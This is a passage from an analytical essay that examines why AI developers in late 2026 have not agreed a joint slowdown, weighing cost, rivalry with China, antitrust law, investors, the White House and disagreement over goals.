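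If an auditor finds a serious fault at one signatory, the Accord requires that company to repair it but not to pause training in the meantime, and it requires nothing of the other five. This may be because two of the signatories, Nvidia and Meta, were unlikely to sign a text that obliged anyone to slow down. Nvidia earns its money when developers buy more chips, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied two weeks earlier that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

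### Cost and dependence on rivals

Developers moved much faster to bring in evaluators than to set joint limits. METR's team had started work at Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's September essay, and OpenAI signed its agreements a month later. The essay had also called for common limits on the rate of progress, but none existed by early December.

Unlike agreeing to joint limits, admitting evaluators burdens a company little and doesn't require it to wait for a rival. Other steps developers took in 2026 help show which difference mattered.

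| | A company can act alone | Rivals have to act too |
|---|---|---|
| Costs little | Embedded evaluators, within weeks | Safety collaboration and the Accord, both by the end of September |
| Costs more | OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's delay, lasting weeks | Joint limits on development, none agreed |

Developers failed to act only when a step both required a significant sacrifice and depended on rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up weeks of work in steps that didn't depend on rivals, and competitors signed the Accord together when it didn't require such a sacrifice. This is what one would expect if each company feared holding back while the others did not, as in the earlier example with four developers.

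But the steps in the bottom row require different levels of sacrifice. Anthropic gave up far less in its six-week delay than developers would in the year-long joint slowdowns that some researchers want, so the sacrifice involved could still be the main obstacle to a long slowdown. A joint six-week pause would be a better test. Anthropic should lose less ground to its rivals in a joint pause than it did in its own delay, because they would stop too. No developer is known to have proposed such a pause.

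### Developers who hadn't committed

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have slowed, could have signed a text that left space for others to sign, or at least made a smaller pact between themselves. They did neither, which suggests that missing developers were not the only obstacle. The missing developers may still have mattered a great deal if the two companies judged that pausing alone would give Google the lead. Google gave them reason to think so. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents.

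The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputed in August that developers were in a prisoner's dilemma. In a post quoted by thezvi, he argued that the situation had become so dangerous that stopping alone was rational, and that each laboratory that stopped would make it easier for others to do the same. If he was right, OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay might have led a third company to slow down, but none is known to have done so. This is only weak evidence against Irving, because both companies kept doing other work and OpenAI stopped after a security failure, which gave its rivals an easy reason to treat the pause as OpenAI's own problem.

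Competition with China explains the lack of a long slowdown better than the lack of a short one. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a year-long stop could use up the whole lead. A six-week stop would do so only if the lead were much smaller. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared testing before release; a speed limit on recursive self-improvement; and a broad slowdown or pause. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

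The policy analyst Samuel Hammond also wants American companies to solve their own collective action problem before addressing China. Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows that a Chinese developer will sign an international text, but that text required little of its signatories.

### Checking compliance and competition law

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". This plausibly explains why developers haven't agreed to limit training, which rivals can't observe. But if checking were the main difficulty, one would expect them to have agreed first to delay releases, which are public. No inspector would be needed to confirm that four companies had each postponed their next model by a month, yet they haven't agreed to that either.

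Checking also became somewhat easier once Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators in, but no joint limit followed. In the Accord, Google, Meta and xAI promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator but did not promise to give it employee-like access. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that until companies make their commitments firm and public, independent audits will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

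Antitrust law better explains why developers did not jointly delay releases, since an agreement between competitors to withhold products is among the legally riskiest they could make. A company held back mainly by the law would presumably slow down on its own, which is legal, and seek legal protection for a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI did slow down on their own, and by October AI companies had asked for a broad antitrust exemption. But no developer is known to have asked the Justice Department to review a specific proposal for a pause, and Google, Meta and xAI are not known to have slowed their training.

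Congress was considering only a much narrower exemption. Kitson reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, said to have been included in a defence act, would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. It would reduce the risk of existing safety collaboration but not of a joint pause.

The antitrust explanation is hard to rule out, because a careful lawyer would advise a company not to draft a pact with its rivals. The absence of a draft could therefore reflect either fear of the law or a lack of interest. A request to the Justice Department would help distinguish the two, since a company would have little reason to make one unless it wanted a joint pause.

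### Investors and the White House

Every developer has a financial reason to hesitate over a slowdown. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a long slowdown could hurt many people who own no shares in a frontier developer. Stock market listings were probably not decisive, however, because Anthropic decided to delay pre-training before its own. Its October prospectus mentioned the decision, though Amodei didn't announce it until 30 November. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI put off its listing in September, which removed one source of pressure, but it came no closer to a joint limit.

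A company may resist slowing down because it fears earning less than it could or because it fears earning less than its rivals, and a joint pause would solve only the second problem. OpenAI's November essay points to the second fear. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the essay asks for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. But developers have also committed enormous sums to data centres, which they have to pay for even if every rival stops too. A company could therefore sincerely complain about unfair competition and still find a joint pause of several months too expensive.

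White House opposition has mostly affected laws and official rules. A draft executive order in May would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) quotes a consultant as saying that Trump delayed signing it after objections from industry and from David Sacks. The order he signed in June allowed 30 days. The White House therefore weakened the measure partly because people in the technology industry asked it to.

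Companies can agree privately to slow down without the president's approval, and Trump didn't prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from slowing down. In the summer, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios. No joint slowdown formed in 2023 or 2024 either, when President Biden was more willing to regulate AI, though few company leaders wanted one then. Trump's opposition probably affects the prospects for a joint pause mostly through competition law. His appointees decide whether to prosecute one, and his administration would have to take part in any voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which could offer some protection.

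### Disagreement about the goal

Even people who publicly support slowing down want different things. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who says he signed the July letter, wrote that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". On this view, the slowdown is meant to prevent a future explosion in capabilities, and no developer has to slow down yet. Hammond extrapolated the recent trend in release dates to roughly one new frontier model per day by January 2027, though he doubted that daily releases would make sense. Google released four models in about five weeks, which was fast but well below that rate.

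Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development undesirable as well as infeasible, so better inspection or an antitrust waiver wouldn't be enough to make him support a general pause. But according to Axios reporting reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at OpenAI and his own company, Anthropic, believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the July letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%, though he says his figure changes from day to day.

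This disagreement explains the lack of a general pause better than any of the practical obstacles do. It explains the lack of a conditional agreement less well, because developers who think it is too early to slow down could still sign a pact that takes effect when AI research accelerates past an agreed rate. But they would have to settle the rate in advance, and that might expose how much they disagree.

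### No text and no convener

Companies signed quickly when a government gave them a text to sign, both in Seoul and at the White House. This suggests that a joint slowdown has not formed partly because there is no text and no convener. But both texts required little, so the signings don't show that companies would sign a more demanding one.

Developers are able to write an agreement. Anthropic drafted a federal bill within weeks of Amodei's September essay, and its lawyers could presumably have drafted a two-page pact as quickly if the company had wanted one and thought it legal. When John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter, he wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, but no laboratory has published such a design.

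Hammond's proposal comes closest. He suggests an industry consortium under the Defense Production Act, with narrow antitrust exemptions. It would fund an independent body to evaluate models, collect incident reports, monitor companies' internal use of their models and enforce "a protocol for coordinated delays / slowdowns". But the proposal is a paragraph in an online post and has no thresholds, penalties or signatories.

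The statements made on and around 30 November did not produce a joint commitment. Amodei addressed his proposals to Congress, and OpenAI gave other laboratories nothing to sign. Ya Libnan reports that Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation". By 4 December no developer was known to have sent its rivals a draft. Burnham had offered to convene governments, but his summit was still 11 months away.
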